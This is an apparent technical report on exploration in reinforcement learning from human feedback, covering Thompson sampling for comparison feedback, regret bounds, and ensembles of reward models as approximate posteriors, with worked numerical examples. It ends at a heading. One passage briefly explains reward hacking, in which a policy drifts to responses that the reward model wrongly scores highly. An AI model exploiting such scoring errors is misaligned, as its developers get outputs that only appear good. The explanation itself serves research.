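# Thompson sampling and reward-model ensembles for exploration in reinforcement learning from human feedback

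## What does exploration mean when a model learns from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network learns to predict those picks, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that this network scores highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as a helpful tone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with the success of ChatGPT's release.

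Human comparisons are expensive, so it matters which ones a developer pays for. Lambert estimates that a single human judgement costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. Exploration is a way to choose which comparisons to collect. In reinforcement learning, exploring means trying an action whose value is uncertain in order to learn about it. In RLHF the actions are responses, so exploring means showing a person a response whose value is still uncertain given the data so far. The methods in this report do this with ensembles, which are groups of reward models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty, and with Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible reward function at random and picks the response it scores highest.

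### One round of training

One prompt in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) contains a remark about how much of our water comes from foods like lettuce and melons. The task is to say whether the sentiment is negative or positive, without giving reasons. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes two responses, which together with the prompt form a query. A rater reads the query and picks one of the responses, and that choice is the label.

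Two updates follow. The first changes the reward model, which scores responses to prompts. It is usually a language model with a small added part, called a head, that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number. The update raises the score of the response the rater picked relative to the score of the other response. The second update changes the policy. In the version that Asghari and colleagues use, the training signal for a response is the predicted probability that it beats the other response, minus one half. A response with a 73% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.23 and becomes more likely in future, while the other gets −0.23 and becomes less likely. The next round then starts, with the updated policy writing the responses. In the loop described in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025), the reward model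 trains on the labels from every round so far.

The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, an old assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons. It makes the chance that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ on prompt $x$ depend only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

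Suppose the two rewards are 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and the first response wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same answer, so the scores have no absolute zero. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the choice the rater actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

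In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the favourite and 1.31 if the rater picks the other response. The gradient with respect to the gap between the two scores is about 2.7 times as large in the second case, so surprising labels change the reward model most.

### Why it matters which responses the rater sees

A label directly gives information only about the two responses being compared. For the prompt about water, Asghari and colleagues sampled sixteen responses and used their model of reward uncertainty to pick the pairs whose comparisons should be least and most informative. The first pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The second was "positive" and "Neutral." Each comparison uses one label, but the first can teach the reward model at most something about wording, while the second can teach it something about how people read the remark.

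A good response that never appears is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues point out that if the policy gives the best response a small probability, ordinary sampling may never produce it, and training can then settle on a merely decent one. Suppose there are 20,000 queries, and so 40,000 sampled responses. A kind of response that the policy writes once in a thousand tries will appear about forty times, but one that it writes once in a million tries has only about a 4% chance of appearing at all.

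The loop can also keep errors from being corrected. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few unlucky labels can make a whole region of responses look poor. The policy then samples that region less, so few new labels come from it, and the mistake can persist for many rounds.

A reward model is a neural network that generalises, so it will score even kinds of response that no rater has seen, based on their resemblance to familiar ones. But nobody has checked those scores against a person's judgement, and they may be too high or too low.

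*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) gave the two basic approaches the names that most later work uses. Passive exploration, the standard practice, samples two responses from the policy and sends them to the rater. Active exploration tailors the query to make the rater's answer useful, typically by sampling many candidates and using the reward model to help choose two. Passive exploration still explores because sampling is random. Asghari and colleagues rely on this when they let the policy choose each next token at random from its five most likely ones. If the policy always took the most likely token, it would write the same response twice, and the rater's label would provide no information.

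### Offline and online collection

Developers also choose when to collect the labels. In offline RLHF, the policy writes all the responses before any preference training. Raters label them, the developer fits a reward model once, and the policy trains against it. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) attributes the limits of this approach to the quality of the preference data and the reference policy, both of which are fixed from the start. In online RLHF, the current policy writes the responses, so the queries improve as the policy does. Asghari and colleagues update the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 labels. They also test an intermediate version, called periodic, that collects 400 batches (25,600 labels), trains a new reward model and policy from scratch on all the data so far, and uses the new policy to write the responses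 for the next 400 batches.

Whether a system is online is separate from whether it explores actively, though "online" methods and "exploring" methods tend to appear in the same papers. An online system can be passive if it draws fresh samples from the latest policy but doesn't select among them. A system can also explore actively while its policy stays frozen, as in the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues, where only the reward model learns. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that an algorithm must be online and explore actively to make good use of its labels, and that most earlier methods fail to do at least one of these.

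Commercial practice with paid raters looks more like the periodic version. Lambert describes contracts in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. An algorithm that needs answers to one batch of 64 queries before it can generate the next 64 would not fit easily into such a contract.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Active exploration needs some idea of what the reward model has yet to learn, and a predicted preference of 50% is not enough because it can have two causes. The two responses may be equally good, so raters split evenly. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or randomness in the labels themselves. A thousand more labels on that pair would confirm the 50% but make the next rater no easier to predict. Alternatively, the data may be so thin that one reward function consistent with the labels gives the first response a 90% chance of being preferred and another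 gives it 10%. The average is still 50%, but this uncertainty is epistemic, and a handful of labels would resolve most of it.

A single reward model outputs the same number in both situations. To tell them apart, a learner needs some representation of the range of reward functions that fit the labels so far. In Bayesian statistics, this is called the posterior.

### RLHF as a contextual dueling bandit

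The theory of exploration comes from bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must decide which to play. In a dueling bandit, the gambler plays two at a time and learns only which did better. In a contextual bandit, the gambler gets some information about the situation before each choice. Liu and colleagues describe RLHF as a contextual dueling bandit. The prompt is the context, the two responses are the actions, and the feedback is a single random draw of the winner from the preference oracle, meaning whatever supplies the labels. Every possible text is an action, so RLHF has far more actions than the gambler has machines, and no learner can try them all.

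Regret measures how much worse the learner's choices were than the best available. For one round, with $y_t^\star$ the best response to the prompt, Liu and colleagues define it as

$$R_t = P(y_t^\star \succ y_t \mid x_t) + P(y_t^\star \succ y_t' \mid x_t) - 1$$

If both responses are as good as the best one, each probability is one half and the regret is zero. If the best possible response has a reward of 2, it beats the first response in the earlier pair (reward 1.5) with probability 0.62 and the second (reward 0.5) with probability 0.82, so the regret is 0.44. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the paper also expresses regret in units of reward, as the best reward minus the average reward of the two responses shown, which is 2 − 1 = 1 in this example.

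Zhang and colleagues define regret differently. Their "preference regret" is how much more often the best response would beat a fixed second response than the policy's response does. In the example this is 0.82 − 0.73, or about 0.09. A weak second response adds to the regret under the first definition but is only a basis for comparison under this one, so a guarantee proved for one kind of regret does not automatically apply to the other.

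### Who gives the labels

Whether a weak second response matters depends on who reads it. Liu and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the first, the labels come from users of a live product. For example, ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user came for help, so both answers should be good, and the natural quantity to minimise is the regret summed over all rounds. Bandit theorists call this setting explore and exploit.

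In the second situation, the developer pays people to compare responses. Nobody depends on the answers, so a strange or poor response is acceptable if comparing it improves the reward model. The goal is to get the best final model from a given number of labels, which the bandit literature calls best-arm identification.

The two goals can favour different queries from the same candidates. Suppose one response is almost certainly good and another is probably bad but possibly excellent. The second may well be worth showing to a paid rater for a label, but a user would get a bad response each time it failed. Liu and colleagues say that in the paid setting the quality of the two responses is not important so long as the experience helps learning. That seems right as a statement of the objective, though comparing two very bad responses will rarely reveal much about the best response.

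### From rewards to better responses

A reward model only scores text, and there are several ways to use those scores to get better responses. The simplest is best-of-N, which samples N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. Dwaracherla and colleagues use it instead of training the policy because it takes little compute and because their results then don't depend on the sensitive settings of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. However, it can only choose among the N responses that the policy writes.

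Training the policy directly removes that limit but brings a danger. The reward model is trustworthy only near the responses it has seen labels for, and a policy that trains hard against it can drift into regions where high scores are errors (reward hacking). The usual safeguard is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the policy maximises

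$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, normally the model before preference training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull back towards it. This objective has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

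The solution shows why the penalty affects exploration. With $\beta$ at 0.5, one extra unit of reward makes a response about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others, but a response that started at one in a million is still very unlikely. Weakening the penalty lets rare responses rise further, but only if the reward model has already learned that they are good. Li and colleagues cite a result by Xie and colleagues (2024) that the number of labels passive exploration needs can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. This result applies to hard cases and does not establish how common they are.

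Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Because the exact solution ties rewards to probabilities, one can turn it round and read a reward off the policy itself, as $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when two responses meet in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that trains the policy straight from labels:

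$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning and works with offline or online labels. But on its own it yields a single implicit reward function, with no measure of how uncertain that function is. Liu and colleagues therefore train the policy with DPO and use a separate ensemble of reward models to choose the queries.

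### Why the raters are usually simulated

Almost no experiments in this field collect preference labels from people. Cost is part of the reason. Asghari and colleagues compare four algorithms with 200,000 training prompts, so a full run of each would need 800,000 labels, before any repeats or tuning. Recorded datasets are also of little help, because each exploration rule picks its own pairs from responses the policy has just written, and those pairs have no existing labels.

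Experiments usually replace human raters with a large reward model. Asghari and colleagues built theirs on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained it on real human choices. It scores both responses, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores into the probability that one is preferred, and the label is sampled using that probability. Their policy was a much smaller model, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma. Dwaracherla and colleagues similarly paired a Gemini Pro rater with a smaller Gemini Nano policy. In both studies, the size gap is meant to reflect that people's preferences are presumably more complicated than anything the learner can represent.

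These two simulated raters are in some ways easier to learn from than people. They follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the assumption behind the learner's loss is true by construction. Lambert notes that people's choices can be inconsistent from one pair to the next, shift over a long labelling session and depend on how the screen presents the options. In both studies, the simulator supplies the training labels and also the win rate, which is the average probability that the trained model's response beats that of a fixed comparison model. A high win rate therefore shows that the learner has learned the simulator's preferences, and how far that carries over to people depends on how well the simulator imitates them.

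Liu and colleagues used a deterministic rater in their main experiments, which removes aleatoric uncertainty. They saw this as a weakness and ran a further test with GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, as the judge. The learning curves became noticeably noisier.

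## How does Thompson sampling work when the feedback is a comparison?

Thompson sampling began as a way of assigning patients to treatments. *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (Thompson, 1933) considers how a small amount of data can guide a decision that can't wait for more. Suppose the evidence so far gives one of two treatments a probability $P$ of being better. Thompson proposed giving that treatment to a share $P$ of the next patients.

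Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, justified the rule by symmetry. A patient wrongly gets the first treatment with probability $P(1-P)$ and wrongly gets the second with the same probability, and no other share makes the two risks equal. The total risk, $2P(1-P)$, is never lower than the risk of always giving the treatment that looks better, but data keep arriving on both treatments. Thompson simulated the rule, shuffling ball bearings in a cardboard box to make each random assignment. In one simulated trial, the first treatment always failed and the second failed about half the time. Over four runs of 40 assignments, the rule chose the first treatment only 5, 9, 7 and 5 times.

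### One draw and a greedy choice

The modern version doesn't require anyone to calculate $P$. The learner draws one reward function from the posterior, and a response gets picked exactly when that function ranks it first, so

$$\Pr(\text{pick } y) = \Pr_{r \sim p(r \mid \mathcal{D})}\Big(y = \arg\max_{b}\, r(x,b)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labels so far. The right-hand side is the posterior probability that $y$ is the best response. This works for any number of responses, whereas Thompson could not show that the box gave exact probabilities of being best with more than two treatments.

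For example, the reward posteriors for two responses to the same prompt might be normal and independent. The first has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The second has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, because the reward model was trained on few similar responses. A greedy rule always picks the first response because its mean is higher. The second reward minus the first has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.6^2} \approx 0.63$. This difference is positive with probability 0.38, so Thompson sampling picks the second response 38% of the time.

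Now suppose that raters compare these two responses, and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Bayes' rule then gives the following shares.

| Labels so far | Chance that Thompson sampling picks the second response |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| One, won by the second response | 50% |
| One, won by the first response | 27% |
| Twenty, of which the second response won 13 | 82% |
| Twenty, of which the second response won 7 | 10% |

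Thompson sampling often shows a response of uncertain quality while that response might be the better one, and shows it less and less if it keeps losing comparisons. This means nobody has to set a schedule for how much to explore.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows that Thompson sampling also avoids wasted exploration. In one example, the first of three actions succeeds about 60% of the time and the second about 40%, after a thousand trials of each. The third also has an expected success rate of 40%, but after only a few trials. Thompson sampling picks the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A rule that explores by picking actions at random would try the second as often as the third, though the second has almost no chance of being best.

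They also warn that Thompson sampling is often misread as drawing a plausible outcome, when it actually draws a plausible success rate. In RLHF, the learner draws a reward function, which reflects epistemic uncertainty, rather than simulating a noisy rater. If it simulated the rater, the aleatoric uncertainty would never shrink, and the learner would keep showing inferior responses however many labels it had.

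### Why the second response is a separate problem

Ordinary Thompson sampling picks one action and observes its reward, but a rater who compares responses needs two. Each pick could be paired with a fixed opponent, such as a response from the original model, but the labels would become less informative as the picks improved. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is better than the opponent by 4 units of reward wins 98.2% of the time, and one that is better by 5 wins 99.3%. Telling those two responses apart would take hundreds of labels.

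Running Thompson sampling twice gives a stronger opponent, but both draws may select the same response, which happens 53% of the time in the example above. Comparing a response with itself provides no information about the reward function, because the Bradley–Terry probability is $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ under every reward function.

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, point out that a learner judged on regret can't ban comparisons of an option with itself. To stop regret from growing, it usually has to end up comparing the winner with itself. But if it settles too early on comparing some other option with itself, it gets no more information that could correct the mistake.

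### The 2016 algorithm

Wu and Liu worked with a fixed list of $m$ options and no reward function. Their algorithm records wins and losses for every pair of options, and each pair's record defines a posterior for the probability that one option beats the other. The goal is to find the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others.

The algorithm also computes a confidence interval for each pair. If option $i$ has won $w$ of its $n$ comparisons with option $j$ by round $t$, the interval is

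$$\frac{w}{n} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \log t}{n}}$$

Wu and Liu set $\alpha$ to 0.51 in their experiments. At round 1,000, an option that has won 35 of 100 comparisons has an upper bound of 0.54, so it might still be the better of the pair. If it has won 140 of 400, the upper bound is 0.44, and the algorithm treats it as the loser.

To choose the first option, the algorithm counts how many rivals each option would beat if every win probability equaled its upper bound, and keeps only the options with the highest count. It then samples a win probability for every pair from the posteriors and picks the remaining option that beats the most rivals under those samples.

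To choose the second option, the algorithm makes a fresh draw of each other option's chance of beating the first, and gives the first option itself a value of exactly one half. It leaves out any option whose lower bound on this chance is above one half, since that option almost certainly beats the first and another comparison would add little. It then picks the option with the highest remaining value. If no remaining rival's draw is above one half, the first option is compared with itself.

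Wu and Liu use an extreme case to show why the bounds matter. Option 1 beats every other option with probability 0.501. Option 2 narrowly loses to option 1 but beats all the rest with certainty. In a typical draw, option 2 beats nearly every other option while option 1 beats only about half of them, so without the bounds the algorithm could keep choosing option 2 for a very long time. With the bounds, the algorithm rules out option 2 once it has compared the two enough times.

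Wu and Liu prove that this algorithm has a regret of order $m^2 \log T$ after $T$ rounds, as long as no two options are exactly tied. If one option beats all the others, and in most practical cases where none does, the regret is of order $m\log T + m^2 \log\log T$. The $\log T$ factor grows very slowly, only doubling as $T$ goes from a thousand to a million. But the constants grow with the inverse square of how far each win probability is from one half, so regret is higher when options are closely matched. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) adds that regret also rises with the number of joint winners, because the algorithm breaks ties at random and keeps exploring all of them.

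In tests on five search-ranking functions with a single overall winner, double Thompson sampling had lower regret than every earlier algorithm Wu and Liu tried. It also performed well when labels arrived late or in batches, which matters when labels are bought weekly. Wu and Liu found that the upper bounds seldom ruled out any options, and they suspect that their regret bounds are loose.

### The version for language models

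A language model can't keep a win–loss record for every pair of responses, since it may never write the same response twice. Dwaracherla and colleagues replaced the records with a posterior over reward functions, which can score any text. Their procedure for one prompt is short:

1. Sample $N$ candidate responses from the policy.
2. Draw one reward function from the posterior (with an ensemble, this can mean picking a member at random) and take the candidate it scores highest.
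3. Draw another reward function independently and take its top candidate.
4. If both picks are the same response, repeat step 3.
5. If $K$ draws have all given that response, choose the second one uniformly at random from the candidates.

Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 of being the best. If the first draw picks the leading candidate, the second candidate in the query is one of the other three, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in proportion to their chances of being the best (setting aside the rare fallback). The top two candidates are compared in about half of all queries.

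The fallback matters more as the posterior narrows. If one candidate has a 95% chance of being best and $K$ is 10, all ten draws will return it about 60% of the time, and the rater will then compare it with a random candidate. These comparisons can reveal that the learner is confident in the wrong candidate, but in most of them the favoured candidate will win easily.

A reward function makes much of the 2016 algorithm unnecessary. Within a single draw, the response with the highest reward beats the most others and also has the highest chance of beating the first pick. Wu and Liu's two phases therefore reduce to taking the top response from each of two draws.

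The confidence bounds are gone too. Losing them matters less than the trap with option 2 suggests, because that trap can't arise under the Bradley–Terry model. If option 1 has a higher reward than option 2, it also beats any third option more often than option 2 does. Real raters may not be so consistent, and then a single reward function is the wrong model.

Banning comparisons of a response with itself changes the algorithm's purpose. If the second-best candidate is always 0.2 units of reward below the best, every query adds at least 0.1 to regret, so total regret grows linearly and the logarithmic guarantee no longer holds. A developer who pays for labels should accept this, since a self-comparison wastes money. A live product can avoid the added regret by showing most users only one answer. Liu and colleagues use the same redraw rule for live users. For paid raters, they replace the second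 draw with the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain.

### Guarantees when every prompt is new

Wu and Liu's proof relies on the same options being available every round. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, prove a result for prompts and responses that keep changing. They assume that the reward is linear and equals $\langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\phi$ turns a prompt $x$ and response $y$ into $d$ known numbers and $\theta$ holds $d$ unknown weights. Their algorithm draws two weight vectors independently from an altered posterior and shows the top response under each, even if both are the same response.

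The alteration comes from *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021), which describes a simple case where plain Thompson sampling does badly. There are two actions and $N$ candidate reward models, all equally likely at the start. Every model gives the first action a reward of 0.5. The true model gives the second action a reward of 1, while every other model gives it less than 0.5. Plain Thompson sampling tries the second action only when it draws the true model, which has probability $1/N$. In all other rounds it plays the first action and learns nothing, because all the models assign that action the same reward. With 10,000 models, it takes 10,000 rounds on average to try the better action once.

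Zhang's remedy, called "feel-good" exploration, gives extra weight to models that predict a high maximum reward on the contexts seen so far. In the example, the true model predicts 1 and the others predict 0.5, so the true model gains weight every round, even when it isn't tried. At the strength Zhang suggests for 10,000 rounds, it reaches even odds after about 1,800 rounds. The extra weight brings Thompson sampling closer to the optimistic methods that add a bonus for uncertainty.

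When the feedback is a comparison, only differences in reward matter, and Li, Zhao and Gu adjust the term to suit. The posterior for the first draw becomes

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p_0(\theta)\exp\Big(\sum_i \Big[-\eta\,\ell_i(\theta) + \mu\big(\max_b r_\theta(x_i,b) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i')\big)\Big]\Big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the prior, $\ell_i$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on label $i$, and $y_i'$ is the response that the other draw chose in that round. The numbers $\eta$ and $\mu$ weight the two parts, and setting $\mu = 0$ recovers plain Thompson sampling. The extra term favours reward functions under which some response would have clearly beaten the opponent. For a language model, the maximum would run over every possible response to each past prompt, so any practical version would have to approximate it with samples.

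With this term, the expected regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per query roughly halves when the number of labels quadruples. Li, Zhao and Gu also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case.

The full bound, however, contains a factor of $10e^B$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of a reward. This factor reflects the earlier problem that labels from lopsided comparisons carry little information. A large $d$ also makes the bound large. If the reward is a linear function of 2,000 numbers from a language model's internal representation, $d\sqrt{T}$ is about 283,000 after 20,000 queries. With rewards between −1 and 1, even a learner that always chose the worst responses could lose at most 40,000, so the bound doesn't rule out any outcome.

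It is also unclear whether the feel-good term is needed in practice. Li, Zhao and Gu ran simulations with 32 options and between 5 and 15 features, and their algorithm had much lower regret than three methods based on confidence bounds. To their surprise, it also did well without the feel-good term. They suspect that the two random draws already vary the pairs enough.

Zhang's example doesn't contradict this, because it describes a worst case. If the prior is right, the true model is the unlucky one only once in $N$ problems, and the first action is best in all the others. Plain Thompson sampling therefore does fine when its regret is averaged over the prior, a measure called Bayesian regret. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, bound Bayesian regret at order $\sqrt{T}$ for comparisons between whole sequences of actions, with no feel-good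 term. Their result covers much richer classes of functions than linear ones. The bound also contains a constant $\kappa$ that grows as the curve linking rewards to preferences flattens. Feng and Fu put $\kappa$ at 2 for the Bradley–Terry model, which looks like a mistake, because the logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4. That makes $\kappa$ at least 4, and it grows exponentially with the largest possible gap in reward.

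*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) reports Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$, smaller than $d\sqrt{T}$, for a method that weighs regret against information gained. The smaller figure omits a factor that depends on the number of meaningfully different linear environments. The logarithm of that number normally grows in proportion to $d$, so including the factor would probably bring the regret back to order $d\sqrt{T}$.

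A Bayesian guarantee depends on how accurate the prior is. For a reward model, the prior is the distribution of functions produced by the network's random starting weights, which nobody chose as a description of what people want. The theorems also assume exact draws from the posterior. Li, Zhao and Gu had to approximate these draws by adding noise to gradient descent even in their small linear simulations, and the approximation is much rougher with a neural network.

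## How can an ensemble of reward models represent uncertainty about the true reward?

Thompson sampling needs draws from the posterior over reward functions, and for a neural network nobody can compute that posterior. Bayes' rule does give its shape. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the reward model, then

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p_0(\theta) \prod_i \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

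The right-hand side is easy to evaluate for one setting of the weights, but drawing a sample requires knowing how that value compares with the value at every other setting. A network with nine billion weights has $2^{9{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings even if each weight can take only two values.

Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, explain why the standard approximations to the posterior don't help much. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around the best-fitting weights. It suits only posteriors with a single peak, and the size of its covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. Even a small head, with 2,000 inputs from a language model and two hidden layers of 128 units, has about 270,000 weights, so the matrix has more than 70 billion entries. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples by taking a long random walk through the possible weights. It doesn't assume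 a Gaussian, but it takes too much computation for a complex model, and the learner would have to repeat the walk whenever new labels arrived.

Ensemble sampling keeps a fixed number of models. Each starts from its own draw from the prior and trains on its own slightly altered copy of the data. To choose a response, the learner picks a member at random, instead of drawing a model from the posterior, and takes the response that member scores highest. Every member then trains on the new label.

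### A case where the ensemble is exact

Suppose the reward of a response is an unknown number $\theta$ with prior $N(0,1)$. The learner gets three measurements $y_1, y_2, y_3$, each equal to $\theta$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. (Raters give choices rather than measurements, but with measurements we can calculate the posterior exactly.) The prior and the three measurements each have precision (inverse variance) 1, and precisions add, so the posterior has precision 4, variance 1/4 and mean $(y_1+y_2+y_3)/4$.

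Now train an ensemble. Member $j$ draws its own prior value $\tilde\theta_j \sim N(0,1)$, adds its own noise $w_{j,i} \sim N(0,1)$ to each measurement, and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} (y_i + w_{j,i} - \theta)^2 + (\theta - \tilde\theta_j)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta_j = \frac{y_1 + y_2 + y_3 + w_{j,1} + w_{j,2} + w_{j,3} + \tilde\theta_j}{4}$$

The measurements are the same for every member, so only the last four terms vary. Each has variance 1, so their sum has variance 4, and dividing the sum by 4 reduces its variance to 4/16 = 1/4. Both this variance and the mean across members match the posterior, so each member is an exact draw from it. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same for any linear model with Gaussian noise.

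Without the added noise, only $\tilde\theta_j/4$ varies between members, so the variance is 1/16. The ensemble is overconfident, with a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.5. If the noise is kept but every member is pulled towards zero, the variance is 3/16. That is closer to the correct 1/4 in this example, but the members of such an ensemble all give the same estimate before there is any data, when they should differ most.

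| Measurements | True posterior variance | Prior draws only | Added noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

An ensemble with prior draws but no added noise underestimates the standard deviation by a larger factor as data accumulate. After 99 measurements, its standard deviation is ten times too small. This affects how often Thompson sampling picks an uncertain response. For example, if a rival response has a reward of exactly 0.5 and the three measurements leave this one with a posterior mean of 0, exact Thompson sampling picks this one 16% of the time, while the ensemble without added noise picks it 2% of the time.

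A developer could compensate by widening the prior draws, but each widening gives the right variance for only one amount of data. Doubling the draws' standard deviation gives the right variance, 0.25, after three measurements, but the variance is four times too large before any measurements (4) and 25 times too small after 99 (0.0004).

Each ensemble member keeps the noise it drew for each measurement. If a single model instead redraws all the noise every round, the total amount of sampling grows with the square of the number of rounds, as Sun, Wang and Xu (2025) point out in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*.

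The derivation also assumes that the choice of what to measure doesn't depend on the ensemble members, but in ensemble sampling it does. If one member's noise makes a response look good, the response will be tested when that member is used to choose, so the next data depend on that noise. Lu and Van Roy warn that this can skew the distribution, and *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) places the same condition on its exactness result for linear models.

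### What the experiments on language models do

Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. both train every ensemble member on the same labels, and neither describes adding noise to the labels. Their ensembles get diversity from the prior draws, which is the overconfident case in the table.

It is hard to say how overconfident these ensembles are in practice. Neural networks that start from different weights can fit the same data differently, which adds some disagreement that the linear example leaves out. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tuned the scale of the members' outputs, trying 0.1, 1 and 10 and keeping whichever worked best, so the spread of their ensemble was partly chosen for performance. Overconfidence matters less for a rule that only ranks pairs by disagreement, like the one Asghari and colleagues use, because shrinking all the variances mostly preserves their order.

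A preference label only records which response won, so Gaussian noise can't be added to it. The usual substitute is bootstrapping, in which each member trains on its own random selection of the data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer gave each observation a 50% chance of entering each member's training set. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) found that adding bootstrapping to prior functions helps if the signal-to-noise ratio varies across inputs. This seems true of preference labels, since the label is pure noise when two responses are equally good and almost certain when one is much better. Bootstrapping would probably help reward models too, though a member that trains on only half the labels also learns less when there are few of them.

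### Building the members

Training separate copies of a large reward model takes a lot of computation, so most designs share the language model and give each ensemble member only its own head. In the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues, the language model stays frozen and ten small heads take its last layer's output as input. The large network runs once per response, and each extra head adds very little computation. The drawback is that all heads use the same representation. If it doesn't distinguish two responses, no head can, and an error that every member shares produces no disagreement.

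The heads need something to play the part of $\tilde\theta_j$. Dwaracherla and colleagues use each head's random starting weights and add a penalty for leaving them:

$$\mathcal{L}_j(\theta) = \sum_i \ell_i(\theta) + \lambda \,\|\theta - \tilde\theta_j\|^2$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on label $i$. The penalty pulls each head towards a different point, whereas ordinary weight decay would pull them all towards zero, and so towards each other. It has the most influence where the labels have little. Dwaracherla and colleagues print the norm without the square, but they describe tuning an L2 penalty, so they probably meant the squared form. When they train on small batches, they reduce $\lambda$ in inverse proportion to the number of labels collected, which keeps the penalty constant relative to the whole dataset, as a prior should be.

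Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer propose a different design, the randomized prior function. Each member is the sum of two networks:

$$r_j(x,y) = f_{\theta_j}(x,y) + p_j(x,y)$$

Each ensemble member predicts reward as the sum of a trained network $f_{\theta_j}$ and a prior function $p_j$, a network with fixed random weights. Training adjusts only $f_{\theta_j}$ so that the sum fits the data. Near labeled data, $f_{\theta_j}$ learns to correct the errors in $p_j$, so the members' predictions become similar. Far from any label, the data don't correct these errors, so the differences between the prior functions remain.

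In the example with three measurements, this design gives the same answer as the penalty, because writing $\theta = \tilde\theta_j + \delta$ and penalising $\delta^2$ only changes the variable. For neural networks the two differ, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer found that prior functions did significantly better in deep reinforcement learning. They suggest that under the penalty, the starting weights both encode the prior and determine how well training goes. With a separate prior network, the starting weights no longer have to encode the prior. They also tested ensembles without any prior. If such an ensemble has been trained only on rewards of zero, it may learn to predict zero everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to try anything new.

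Asghari and colleagues use this design, with 100 fixed prior networks and 100 trained ones on top of a shared language model. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the parameter count.

### A common notation

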